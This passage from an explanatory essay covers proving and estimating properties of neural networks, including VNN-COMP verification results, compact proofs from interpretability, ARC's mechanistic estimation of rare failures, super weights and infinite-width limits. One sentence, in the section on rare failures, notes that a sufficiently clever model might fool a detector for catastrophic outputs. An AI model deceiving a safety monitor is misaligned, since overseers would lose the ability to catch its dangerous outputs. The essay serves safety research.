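If α is 0 or 1, the right-hand side can be as large as 2. But if α = ½, it equals 1 for every x, which proves f(x) is at most 1 across the whole range without considering separate cases. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, automatically adjusts slopes like this one to tighten its bounds.

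In a larger network, even the best slopes may leave the limits too wide. The tool can then choose a unit that might be on or off, treat these as two cases, and calculate tighter limits for each. It closes a case as soon as the limits prove the property there, and splits the remaining cases again. Closing a case settles every on/off pattern inside it, so a good sequence of splits can cover an enormous number of patterns in a few steps. If the splits are chosen badly, the number of open cases keeps doubling until the tool runs out of time.

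### What the tools can prove

The competition's problems show how far these methods reach. They include:

| Network | Weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a box of inputs around a sentence |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice on turning meets ten requirements over stated ranges of flight data |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
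| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays within a range or moves in the right direction |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |

Other problems concern the stability of controllers and the limits of a power grid. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, in which 8 teams worked on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 30 sets.

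α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that broke it in the other 1,182. This success rate of 94% says little about networks in general, because the people who proposed the problems chose them to suit the tools and the time limits. The VGG16 network has by far the most weights, but it accounts for only 18 problems, and the easiest of these change a single pixel. The vision transformers use the same basic architecture as large language models, but their designers kept them to two or three layers to make verification easier, and they label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

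Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. Kaulen tried this with six image classifiers and tested 10,000 properties of each, allowing 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% of the attempts ran out of time. The share was 6.6% for one classifier and 14.3% for a wider version of it. The classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value labelled about 84% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 58% for those trained to resist changes of up to 8/255.

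The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Rounding is another complication because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run networks. The organisers want every tool eventually to produce a proof that an independent program can check. Such proofs would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which came a close second after Anthropic's Claude models wrote its code over two months.

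### Why nobody can enter "harmless"

A tool needs the property written in a formal language, as mathematical conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The newest version of the competition's language can also describe relations between several networks, but someone still has to supply the formula, and nobody has one for "harmless". A developer could attach a second network that scores replies for harm, and prove that the score always stays low. That proof would not rule out harmful replies that the second network failed to recognise. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes the more general claim that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like harm is necessarily incomplete. Even if this is true, developers can prove narrower properties that rule out particular kinds of harm.

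The sentence classifier in the table is a modest attempt at this. One version recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and another recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers generated many rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest box containing all their lists, and used the tools to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. But a rewording they didn't generate may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

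Another set of problems deals with distribution shift. These problems join a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that slants the images, and the tools must prove that the classifier still recognises every image the second network can produce within certain limits. This defines one kind of shift as a precise range of inputs. The proof covers slanted digits only to the extent that the second network draws them realistically, and it does not cover smudged or upside-down digits.

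### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Bounding methods use the numerical values of the weights but not the algorithm the weights implement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding the algorithm leads to shorter proofs. This is probably the clearest experiment so far on deduction from trained weights, because it measures both how long each proof is and how much that proof establishes.

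The team trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has 8,320 weights and a single attention head, which computes a weighted average of information from the four positions. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network and shows that the networks are right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

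The team then studied the weights of one network and found a simple algorithm that the other 150 also use. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they receive. As a result, the network usually outputs the largest number.

The weighted average allows a much shorter proof. Consider the input (5, 20, 40, 12), whose right answer is 40. The last position plays a special role in these networks, so the proof keeps the 12 fixed. It considers simpler inputs that contain the 40, the 12 and at most one other number from the list, such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (20, 20, 40, 12). Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all these simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. The number of cases grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. With some reuse of intermediate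 results, the proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every input. But it guarantees an accuracy of only 95.31%, because it counts an input as wrong whenever it can't show that the network is right.

Even shorter proofs deal with parts of the network separately and assume the worst about how they combine:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
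|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use the weighted average | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Bound the parts separately, with a correction for averages | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also use a crude approximation of the direct path from the last number to the output | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The correction for averages makes a large difference, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one part of a network contributes 0 or 10, depending on a certain number in the input. Another part contributes 0 when the first contributes 0, and −10 when the first contributes 10, give or take 0.1. Their sum is never below −0.1. If we minimize each part separately, we get 0 and −10.1, which only proves that the sum is at least −10.1. This bound is too low because we let the number have different values in the two parts. If we first move the second part's average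 contribution for each value of the number into the first part, the large terms cancel and we get the correct bound of −0.1. We can only know that this will help if we know that the second part depends mainly on that number.

Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the values one would still have to look up to describe the network fully if the explanation were right. The count is about 2³⁰ for the proof that tries every input and between 2¹² and 2¹⁴ for the shorter proofs, so shorter proofs were generally associated with more understanding. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose attention head more closely matched the simple description.

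Small errors in the description were the main obstacle. The pattern of attention comes from multiplying several matrices, and a very simple approximation of their product is nearly exact. Calculating the whole product takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried approximating each matrix separately. Each approximation had only a small error, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. For comparison, 10,000 independent errors of plus or minus 0.001 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for 10 if their signs are unknown.

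Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will be much worse in a hundred-layer network than in a single-layer one. An explanation could let a researcher make accurate predictions and still be too rough to support a proof.

Guarantees about averages are also of limited use for safety. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95.31% could still be wrong on up to 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. If the input distribution shifted to only those inputs, the network could fail every time and the guarantee would still hold.

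*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to obtain guarantees for real language models by extending findings about a single input to all inputs within a small distance of it. It applies this method to BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million weights, and to the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2. For GPT-2, the aim is to show that the predicted next token stays the same. The method widens its calculated limits by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no wrong certificates in 450 checks, but the share of cases they could certify at one distance fell from 54% to 40%. Certificates that depend on a factor chosen because it passed such checks are good evidence, but not proof.

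### Failures too rare to find by testing

If a proof would take too much computation, developers can estimate the failure rate by testing. Suppose a model passes a million independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 3 in a million, the chance of passing them all would be about e⁻³, or 5%. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in a million. But a popular chatbot may answer a billion requests, and a rate of 3 in a million would mean 3,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

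All this assumes that the tests resemble real use. If some users deliberately look for inputs that cause failures, the true rate could be far higher.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to do better by estimating failure rates from the weights, which gives up the certainty of a proof but still relies on reasoning from the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can multiply the three probabilities to get a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the separate probabilities, but it would take around 10¹⁸ to see a single catastrophe.

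The estimate in this example depends almost entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they had a common cause, they might always occur together, and the true probability would be one in a million. ARC therefore needs a way to find every such connection that matters. Estimating the probability of a rare event from the weights also requires a definition of the event, so ARC's plan needs a detector for catastrophic outputs. ARC admits that a sufficiently clever model might fool this detector.

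### Explanations that only a computer can use

ARC bases its hopes on the idea that extreme coincidences in mathematics have reasons. For example, a rough calculation might suggest that a logic circuit with 100 binary inputs should output 1 half the time, when it actually does so only 49% of the time. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, that gap is far too large to be chance. Something in the circuit must explain it, such as two parts that reuse the same inputs, or a design that ignores all but ten of them. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture makes this idea more precise. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a circuit has a property that would be an extreme coincidence in a random circuit, then the property has a short explanation that a computer can check, and almost no random circuit has such an explanation.

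ARC expects the explanation to be up to about as long as the list of weights and perhaps just as hard for a person to read. Such an explanation may not meet the strictest standard of deduction, that people can follow the derivation, but the conclusion must still follow from the network's structure. Suppose a rough calculation predicts an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. An estimator of ARC's kind would correct its estimate for those 100 inputs and leave it at 0 for all the others, because the samples give no structural reason to expect the same output elsewhere. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. It conjectures that, with the right explanation, they can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, and hopes they will be far more accurate for trained networks.

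A good explanation might exist even if nobody can find it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks have behaviours that nobody can find efficiently from the weights. ARC also proposes a version of its conjecture in which a second program monitors training and builds up the explanation as the weights change. ARC thinks this would take about as much computation as the training itself, which would be a large but feasible amount.

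So far, the best results concern networks and problems with random components. In 2025, ARC found ways to match sampling on several mathematical problems, including estimating the chance that a random set of logical conditions holds. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* sets out a common method for such problems. An earlier project had tried to estimate the chance of rare outputs from language models. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, ARC's Jacob Hilton reports that methods that use the model's internals beat ordinary sampling. But the most successful estimators still ran the model, using inputs chosen because they were likely to cause the rare output and then correcting for that choice. The team later turned to simpler networks to develop the theory.

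That theory produced a clear success in 2026. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a way to estimate the average output of ordinary layered networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with random weights and random inputs, without running them. For a single ReLU whose input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average activation is easily calculated as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For a whole network, the algorithm tracks averages, variances and correlations among the activations of one layer, and uses them to estimate the same quantities for the next. Tracking more of these quantities makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

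For a fixed number of layers of n units each, the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. Its advantage was even larger for rare events. Using as much computation as a million samples would take, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million with an error of less than 30%, whereas a million samples would probably not include the event even once. However, the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had done little to optimize it for real hardware.

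These results show that analysing the weights can reveal more than the same amount of testing, at least for some networks. But they depend on the weights being random, which keeps the complicated correlations that the algorithm ignores small. Training can make specific correlations important, and these may be what produces a rare and dangerous behaviour. ARC has launched a public contest to improve the algorithm, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it also uses random networks. Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks for researchers to practise on. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 weights, ARC would consider matching the accuracy of sampling a major breakthrough.

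## When large numbers of parts make a system predictable

ARC can estimate the average output of a wide random network because the effects of many random weights largely cancel. Gases are predictable for a similar reason, which raises the hope that trained networks might be too. One participant in an online discussion about AI safety considered the claim that humans cannot secure matrices of 175 billion numbers, the number of weights in OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. The participant compared this to claiming that humans cannot secure an engine because it contains 10²³ gas molecules. Engineers build safe engines without tracking individual molecules, since large collections often follow simpler laws than their parts do.

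The participant claimed only that having a huge number of parts doesn't prove a system is unpredictable, not that AI will be easy to make safe. That claim is right, but whether neural networks resemble gases in this respect depends on what makes a gas predictable.

### Self-averaging

Suppose a total is the sum of N independent parts, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ (its typical distance from the mean). The expected total is Nμ. Some parts will be above average and others below, so their deviations partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only √N σ. Relative to the total, the fluctuation is

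√N σ / (N μ) = (σ/μ) × 1/√N.

A hundred coin tosses give 50 heads, give or take 5, which is 10% of the expected number. A million tosses give 500,000 heads, give or take 500, which is only 0.1%. Physicists call this shrinking of relative fluctuations self-averaging.

In a gas at a steady temperature, the kinetic energy of one molecule typically differs from the average by about 80%. The total for 10²³ molecules typically differs from its average by only about 3 parts in 10¹². Pressure is proportional to this total, so a gauge gives a steady reading even though nobody knows the speed of any molecule. For 175 billion weights, with a standard deviation equal to the mean, the same calculation gives about 2 parts in a million. But it applies only to totals of independent parts of comparable size.

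### Weights that depend on one another

Gas molecules collide, so they are not perfectly independent, but each collision directly affects only two molecules and its traces soon fade. A weak link between all the parts does much more damage. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the relative fluctuation of the total is

(σ/μ) × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) ρ),

which never falls below (σ/μ) × √ρ, however large N becomes. With ρ = 0.01, a total of 175 billion parts is no steadier than a total of 100 independent ones.

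A network's starting weights are usually independent, but training then adjusts all of them together to reduce a single measure of error. One result is the channels that de Jong and colleagues derived, which form because strong weights strengthen the weights next to them.

Even independent parts can have an unpredictable total, because weights can be positive or negative. If the expected value of each part is zero, the expected total is zero too, so the size of the fluctuations relative to it is undefined. For example, 10,000 products that are each +1 or −1 at random typically add up to around +100 or −100. That is small compared with 10,000, but if the sum is the input to a ReLU, its sign determines whether the unit is on, and the sum is about equally likely to be positive or negative however many products there are. We can therefore predict the average activation of a wide random layer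 but not which of its units will be on.

### A weight that outweighs thousands

No single molecule contributes noticeably to the pressure of a gas. Another participant in the discussion objected that a single weight can matter enormously to a network, and a further one cited "super weights" as evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 other largest ones:

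| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

A perplexity of 5.7 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 5.7 equally likely tokens. Without the super weight, the model produces gibberish. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

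The super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large activation to produce an enormous one. Connections that skip over layers carry this enormous activation through the rest of the network, and it has the same size and position whatever the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored this activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

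Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing one to six weights from each. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights from the same type of layer, with almost no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but that doesn't follow, because a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The largest weights in one of the unaffected models were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in a model that did collapse. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running the model once and looking for spikes in its activations, and nobody has reported doing this for the five unaffected models.

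Yet networks tolerate the loss of most other weights well. Subramanian and colleagues cite work by Jaiswal and others in which 30–50% of a pretrained model's weights could be removed without retraining. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed layers from language models before training them to represent the meaning of texts, and found little loss of performance with 30–50% removed. But it matters which weights are removed. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), removing the smallest weights did the most harm. Two more careful methods kept perplexity close to the original in most models, but one of them raised the perplexity of Falcon 7B from 19.93 to 85.68.

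A participant who doubted that networks are chaotic argued that a model with extremely sensitive weights would train poorly. An experiment by Subramanian and colleagues gives this some support. When they trained only the 4,096 top-ranked super weights in a model with about a billion weights, its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they tried this only once. But ordinary training evidently works despite a few very sensitive weights, since it produced these models.

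A few exceptional parts don't necessarily make a system unpredictable. An engineer can describe the gas in a cylinder by its averages and track the piston separately. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model, few enough to treat one by one. Super weights don't seem to disappear in larger models, however. They found one in the 7-billion-weight Llama, two in the 13-billion version and three in the 30-billion version. Some models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that these models similarly depend heavily on a very small number of their experts.

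Weights that are exceptional only in rare situations are harder to find. The searches described here look for damage to ordinary text, so they could miss a weight like the −2 in the small network f, which has no effect on familiar inputs.

### Totals and single events

Pressure and a model's average loss both combine many small contributions, which may be why scaling laws for loss are so smooth. But many safety questions are about single events, which barely affect an average.

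Adding parts makes their total steadier but also raises the chance that at least one does something extraordinary. If each part independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a disaster, a system of a million parts has a 99.9% chance of being safe. With 10 billion parts, that chance falls to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%.

A real example from chemistry came up in the discussion. Some substances can form more than one type of crystal. Chemists may make one type for years until a more stable type happens to appear, and then find it very hard to make the first type again. These "disappearing polymorphs" involve as many molecules as any gas, but the outcome can depend on a tiny seed crystal that spreads its structure to the rest. The participant who had made the gas comparison noted that with more atoms, the first crystal of the more stable type would appear sooner.

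Another participant thought that predicting AI would be more like predicting the weather than predicting how the Earth radiates heat. The atmosphere has about 10⁴⁴ molecules, far more than an engine, and small volumes of air obey the gas laws well. Yet nobody can forecast the rain in a particular town two months ahead, because small disturbances grow. The Earth's temperature as seen from space, about −18 °C, can be calculated in one line of arithmetic by balancing absorbed sunlight against emitted heat. Whether the atmosphere is predictable therefore depends on which property is being predicted. When a chatbot chooses between two almost equally probable words, a tiny difference can also grow into a large one, because the chosen word becomes part of its next input.

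Some participants pointed out that chemical engineers strictly control the conditions of a reaction because they want the same product every time, whereas people want an AI system to adapt to many different conditions. But weights have an important advantage over molecules, because researchers can measure each one, change it, and run the network again with little effort.

Physicists average over molecules because they cannot know what each one is doing, but an auditor with a trained network knows every weight and can compute their total exactly instead of estimating it. Self-averaging is more useful to someone who has only a training recipe with random starting weights, or who wants to avoid a long calculation.

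### A kettle with finitely many molecules

Even with 10²³ molecules, the pressure of a gas fluctuates slightly, but thermodynamics treats it as perfectly steady. Physicists justify this with the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles N and the volume V both go to infinity while the density N/V stays the same. For pressure, the limit only removes fluctuations of a few parts in 10¹². For phase transitions, such as the boiling of water or the sudden reversal of a magnet, the limit makes the change perfectly sharp, which it never is in a finite system.

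Statistical mechanics calculates the large-scale behaviour of a system from its free energy F:

Z = Σ e^(−H(s)/kT) (sum over all states s)

F = −kT ln Z

Here H(s) is the energy of state s, T is the temperature and k is a constant. Thermodynamics describes a phase transition as a singularity, a point where F or one of its rates of change has a jump, a sharp corner or an infinite peak. In a model magnet with finitely many spins, Z is a finite sum of smooth, positive terms, so its logarithm is smooth too and F has no singularity. The same argument applies to many other finite systems. Taken strictly, it implies that the water in a real kettle never undergoes a phase transition. According to *Less is Different*, physicists were once so unsure whether phase transitions need infinite systems that Kramers put the question to a vote at a meeting in 1937.

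The philosopher Robert Batterman holds that some large-scale behaviour can be explained only by using a limit that no real system reaches. Butterfield quotes him as writing of "genuine physical discontinuities" and insisting that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle". Batterman later admitted that he had spoken sloppily about singularities in real systems, and he accepts that a real system, such as the water in a kettle, has finitely many molecules. His case rests largely on universality, the fact that very different substances behave in the same way near certain phase transitions. He argues that a complete account of the molecules in one substance would not explain why the differences between substances don't matter.

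Butterfield replies that the behaviour can be deduced in the limit and that a weaker form of it already appears in finite systems. He illustrates this with a simplified magnet of N spins in an external field x. Its magnetisation, on a scale from −1 to 1, is

g(x) = −1 if x is at most −1/N

g(x) = Nx if x is between −1/N and 1/N

g(x) = 1 if x is at least 1/N.

As N grows, the sloping part of the graph gets steeper, and in the limit it becomes a jump at x = 0. At a field of x = 0.001, the magnetisation is:

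| Number of spins | g(0.001) | Does the graph have a jump? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | No |
| 100 | 0.1 | No |
| 1,000 | 1 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | No |
| Infinite | 1 | Yes |

The middle column shows that at this field, 1,000 spins are enough to give the same magnetisation as infinitely many, even though the last column makes the infinite magnet look completely different from every finite one. Butterfield concludes that only the steep slope is physically real, but that physicists may treat it as a jump because doing so is convenient and accurate enough. He endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if its free energy becomes singular in the limit. The definition can also require the system to be large enough, which excludes four spins in a square.

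Batterman may still be right that the limit gives the best explanation of why different substances behave alike. But someone who wants to predict how one magnet will behave only needs to know that the limit gives nearly the right number for a magnet of that size, and Butterfield's reply is enough for that.

### Approximations and idealisations

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations, which helps to separate these uses of a limit. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealisation is a second system whose properties inexactly describe the real one. In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton notes that some properties of ordinary thermal systems settle to stable values as the number of components grows. One can take the limit of such a property without supposing that an infinite system has it.

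A roulette wheel, an example Butterfield borrows from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, shows the difference between an approximation and an idealisation. The wheel has N equal arcs, alternately red and black. It may favour one side, but as N grows, the probability of red approaches ½, because every favoured region contains about as much red as black. So ½ is a good approximation for a real wheel with many arcs. But no idealised wheel corresponds to this limit, because infinitely many equal arcs would not fit on a wheel if they had any width and would not cover it if they had none.

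Even when an infinite system exists, its properties may be very different from those of finite ones. Norton therefore proposes treating the infinite idealisations of statistical physics as only approximations. On this view, a result about an infinite system, such as Gu and colleagues' proof of undecidable magnetisation, applies to a real system only if the property in question approaches its value in the infinite system as real systems get larger.

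### Testing a limit

Anyone who uses a limit to draw conclusions about a network should therefore be able to say whether the property converges to its limiting value, how fast it converges, and whether the real network is large enough for the difference to be negligible.

The roulette wheel passes under a condition that can be stated exactly. Let the wheel's stopping position, measured in radians, have a probability density whose slope is never steeper than M. Two neighbouring arcs then differ in probability by at most M(2π/N)². There are N/2 such pairs, so the probability of red differs from ½ by at most

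π²M/N.

With M = 0.1, the wheel can be four times as likely to stop at one point as at the opposite point, but 36 arcs still keep the probability of red within 2.8 percentage points of ½. A cheat who could aim at a single arc would make the density much steeper. At M = 10 the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. For any fixed M, the probability still approaches ½ as the number of arcs grows, but 36 arcs are too few for that limit to be useful. A limit that describes a network well on ordinary inputs could fail in the same way when users search for unusual ones.

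The number of parts needed can also depend on the conditions. Near some phase transitions, the correlation length grows without bound. A finite sample behaves like an infinite one until this length approaches the sample's size. Quantities that would become infinite in an infinite sample then reach a tall, narrow peak instead. Similarly, a thin film can switch from three-dimensional to two-dimensional behaviour when the correlation length reaches its thickness, even if the film contains 10²³ molecules.

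The number of weights can be just as misleading for a network. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, but at each layer it represents a token with only 12,288 numbers. If a random layer had that many independent ReLU units with standard normal inputs, their average activation would typically be within about 1.3% of its limiting value. That may well be accurate enough, but it is thousands of times less precise than the 2 parts in a million we would expect from the total number of weights.

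It is often unknown whether the properties of trained networks converge as the networks grow. For example, nobody has shown that the frequency of a rare, dangerous output approaches a fixed value, or how quickly it would do so. In the most developed limits, the width of each layer goes to infinity, and critics object that many of the resulting laws hold regardless of the data the network learns from.

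## Infinite-width limits of neural networks

Theorists let the width of a network go to infinity for much the same reason that physicists do so with the number of particles. For networks, however, the result depends on how one takes the limit. Consider a network with one input, n hidden units and an overall output factor s:

f(x) = s × [a₁ ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙx)]

Each weight starts as an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As n grows, s has to shrink, or the output would grow without limit. The two standard choices are s = 1/√n and s = 1/n.

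### Lazy and rich training

Before training, the n terms have random signs, so their sum is typically about √n in size. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way. If every aᵢ moves by a small amount δ in the direction that raises the output, the changes add up and the output rises by about s × n × δ. Each weight therefore has to move by about 1/(s × n) to change the output by 1.

| Network with 10,000 hidden units | s = 1/√n = 0.01 | s = 1/n = 0.0001 |
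|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the output before training | About 1 | About 0.01 |
| Movement of each weight that changes the output by 1 | About 0.01 | About 1 |

With s = 1/√n, each weight moves by about 1% of its typical starting size, and by even less in a wider network. The hidden units respond to each input almost exactly as they did before training, so theorists call this regime lazy. With s = 1/n, each weight has to move by about as much as its starting size, however wide the network is. The hidden units then adapt to the data, and this regime is called rich. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) calls the lazy regime the "kernel regime" and the rich regime the "feature learning regime". A feature is something in the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to.

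Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that a single finite network can train either way, and Simon and colleagues have reproduced their experiment. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. The larger network's output factor was α/n, so α = 1 corresponds to the rich scaling and α = √200, or about 14, to the lazy one. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. The loss also fell with α = 30, but the weights hardly moved.

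### Calculating the result of lazy training

The weights of a lazy network move so little that its output is almost a linear function of them. We can therefore replace the network with a linearised version:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights, and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Suppose the objective is squared error and training takes one small step on an example x′ whose correct answer is y′. The step changes the weights by η (y′ − f(x′)) ∇f(x′; θ₀). The output at any other input x then changes by η (y′ − f(x′)) K(x, x′), where

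K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a lesson about x′ affects the answer to x. As *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* (2025) explains, in the lazy limit K no longer depends on the random starting weights and stays the same throughout training. This makes it possible to solve the training process exactly. After time t, the outputs on the training inputs are

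f(t) = e^(−ηKt) f(0) + (1 − e^(−ηKt)) y,

where y lists the correct answers and K is now a table with an entry for every pair of training inputs. For other inputs, *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) gives the output averaged over random starting weights. After long training on the inputs X, this average is K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y. With a single training example x₁ and answer y₁, it is simply y₁ × K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁).

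The two-layer network can be worked out by hand. K(x, x′) is x × x′ if the inputs have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs, because each hidden unit responds either to positive inputs or to negative ones. Suppose the network must return its input unchanged and the only training example is x = 1. After training, it returns every positive input correctly, but its outputs for negative inputs remain at their random starting values. At x = −3, the output averages 0 across networks, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, while the correct answer is −3. If the test inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the expected squared error is 0.25, all of it from negative inputs.

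We deduced all this from the training recipe without training anything, and the same approach works for more complicated tasks. The network learns certain patterns, the eigenvectors of the table K, independently, each at a rate given by a number λ. After time t, a share e^(−ηλt) of the error in a pattern remains. By the time the network has learned 95% of a pattern with λ = 1, it has learned only 3% of one with λ = 0.01. Simon and colleagues report that theorists who take the structure of the input data into account can accurately predict a linearised network's expected test error for any target function. Since the architecture determines K, these predictions also show which functions an architecture learns easily.

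Real networks often learn from fewer examples than the linearised theory predicts, because they adapt their features. Fine-tuning, the extra training that developers give a model after its main training, may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are nearly linear in their weights during this stage.

### One network, two infinite versions

A real network has a fixed width and belongs to many sequences of increasingly wide networks. For example, the network with 10,000 hidden units and s = 0.01 belongs to both the sequence with s = 1/√n and the one with s = 100/n. As n grows, the movement of each weight shrinks to 0 in the first sequence but stays at about 0.01 in the second. So the same network approximates both an infinite network that learns no features and one that learns them, at least slightly.

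These limits are compatible because each describes a whole sequence of networks. But we can't tell whether a particular network learns features just by noting that it is very wide and taking a limit. It is more informative to measure how far its weights and activations move, and to ask whether a movement of 0.01 matters for the prediction we want to make. Simon and colleagues conclude that the lazy limit is probably the wrong one to study, because feature learning is important in practice.

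Whether lazy networks learn features depends on what one measures. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) looks at whole layers and denies that infinite width implies static features. A simple calculation shows how this could be true. If each of 10,000 activations changes by 0.01, the activation vector moves a distance of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Each activation's change shrinks as 1/√width, so this distance stays the same at any width, although it becomes negligible compared with the vector's norm.

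Theorists face similar choices about depth. In networks with connections that skip over layers, they scale down the contribution of each of the L layers so that the total stays finite. Dividing it by L makes the activations change smoothly from layer to layer in the limit, while dividing it by √L makes them wander randomly. Simon and colleagues report that the two scalings lead to qualitatively different solutions in realistic architectures, and that nobody yet knows which limit is more important.

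The order of the limits can matter too. Suppose some property of a network depends on the ratio of its depth to its width, L/n. This ratio goes to 0 if the width goes to infinity first, goes to infinity if the depth does, and can approach any number in between if both grow together. For some pairs of quantities the order makes no difference, provided the network is sensibly scaled. But *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* finds that when a lazy, infinitely wide network becomes very deep, its outputs away from the training inputs no longer depend on the training data. Such a network could not generalise, whereas real deep networks do.

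### Corrections for finite width

In an approach borrowed from physics, Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, start from the infinitely wide network and add corrections. The book is based on research with Boris Hanin. It aims to calculate p(f*), the probability distribution of the trained network's function over random starting weights, as a series:

p(f*) = p₀(f*) + p₁(f*)/n + p₂(f*)/n² + …

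The first term, p₀, is the infinite-width limit, in which the outputs follow a normal distribution. It depends only on the starting function and its first derivative with respect to the weights. In this limit there is no feature learning, and the result of training does not depend on the details of the learning rule, although in real networks it does. The term p₁/n also depends on the second and third derivatives. When Roberts and Yaida include this term, their theory has feature learning and its results depend on the learning rule. Derivatives of fourth and higher order contribute only about 1/n² or less.

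Each layer adds to the deviations from the limit, so the size of the corrections depends on the ratio of depth to width, r = L/n:

| Ratio of depth to width | What Roberts and Yaida find |
|---|---|
| r approaches 0 | The infinite-width limit is accurate, but the network is not deep in any meaningful sense |
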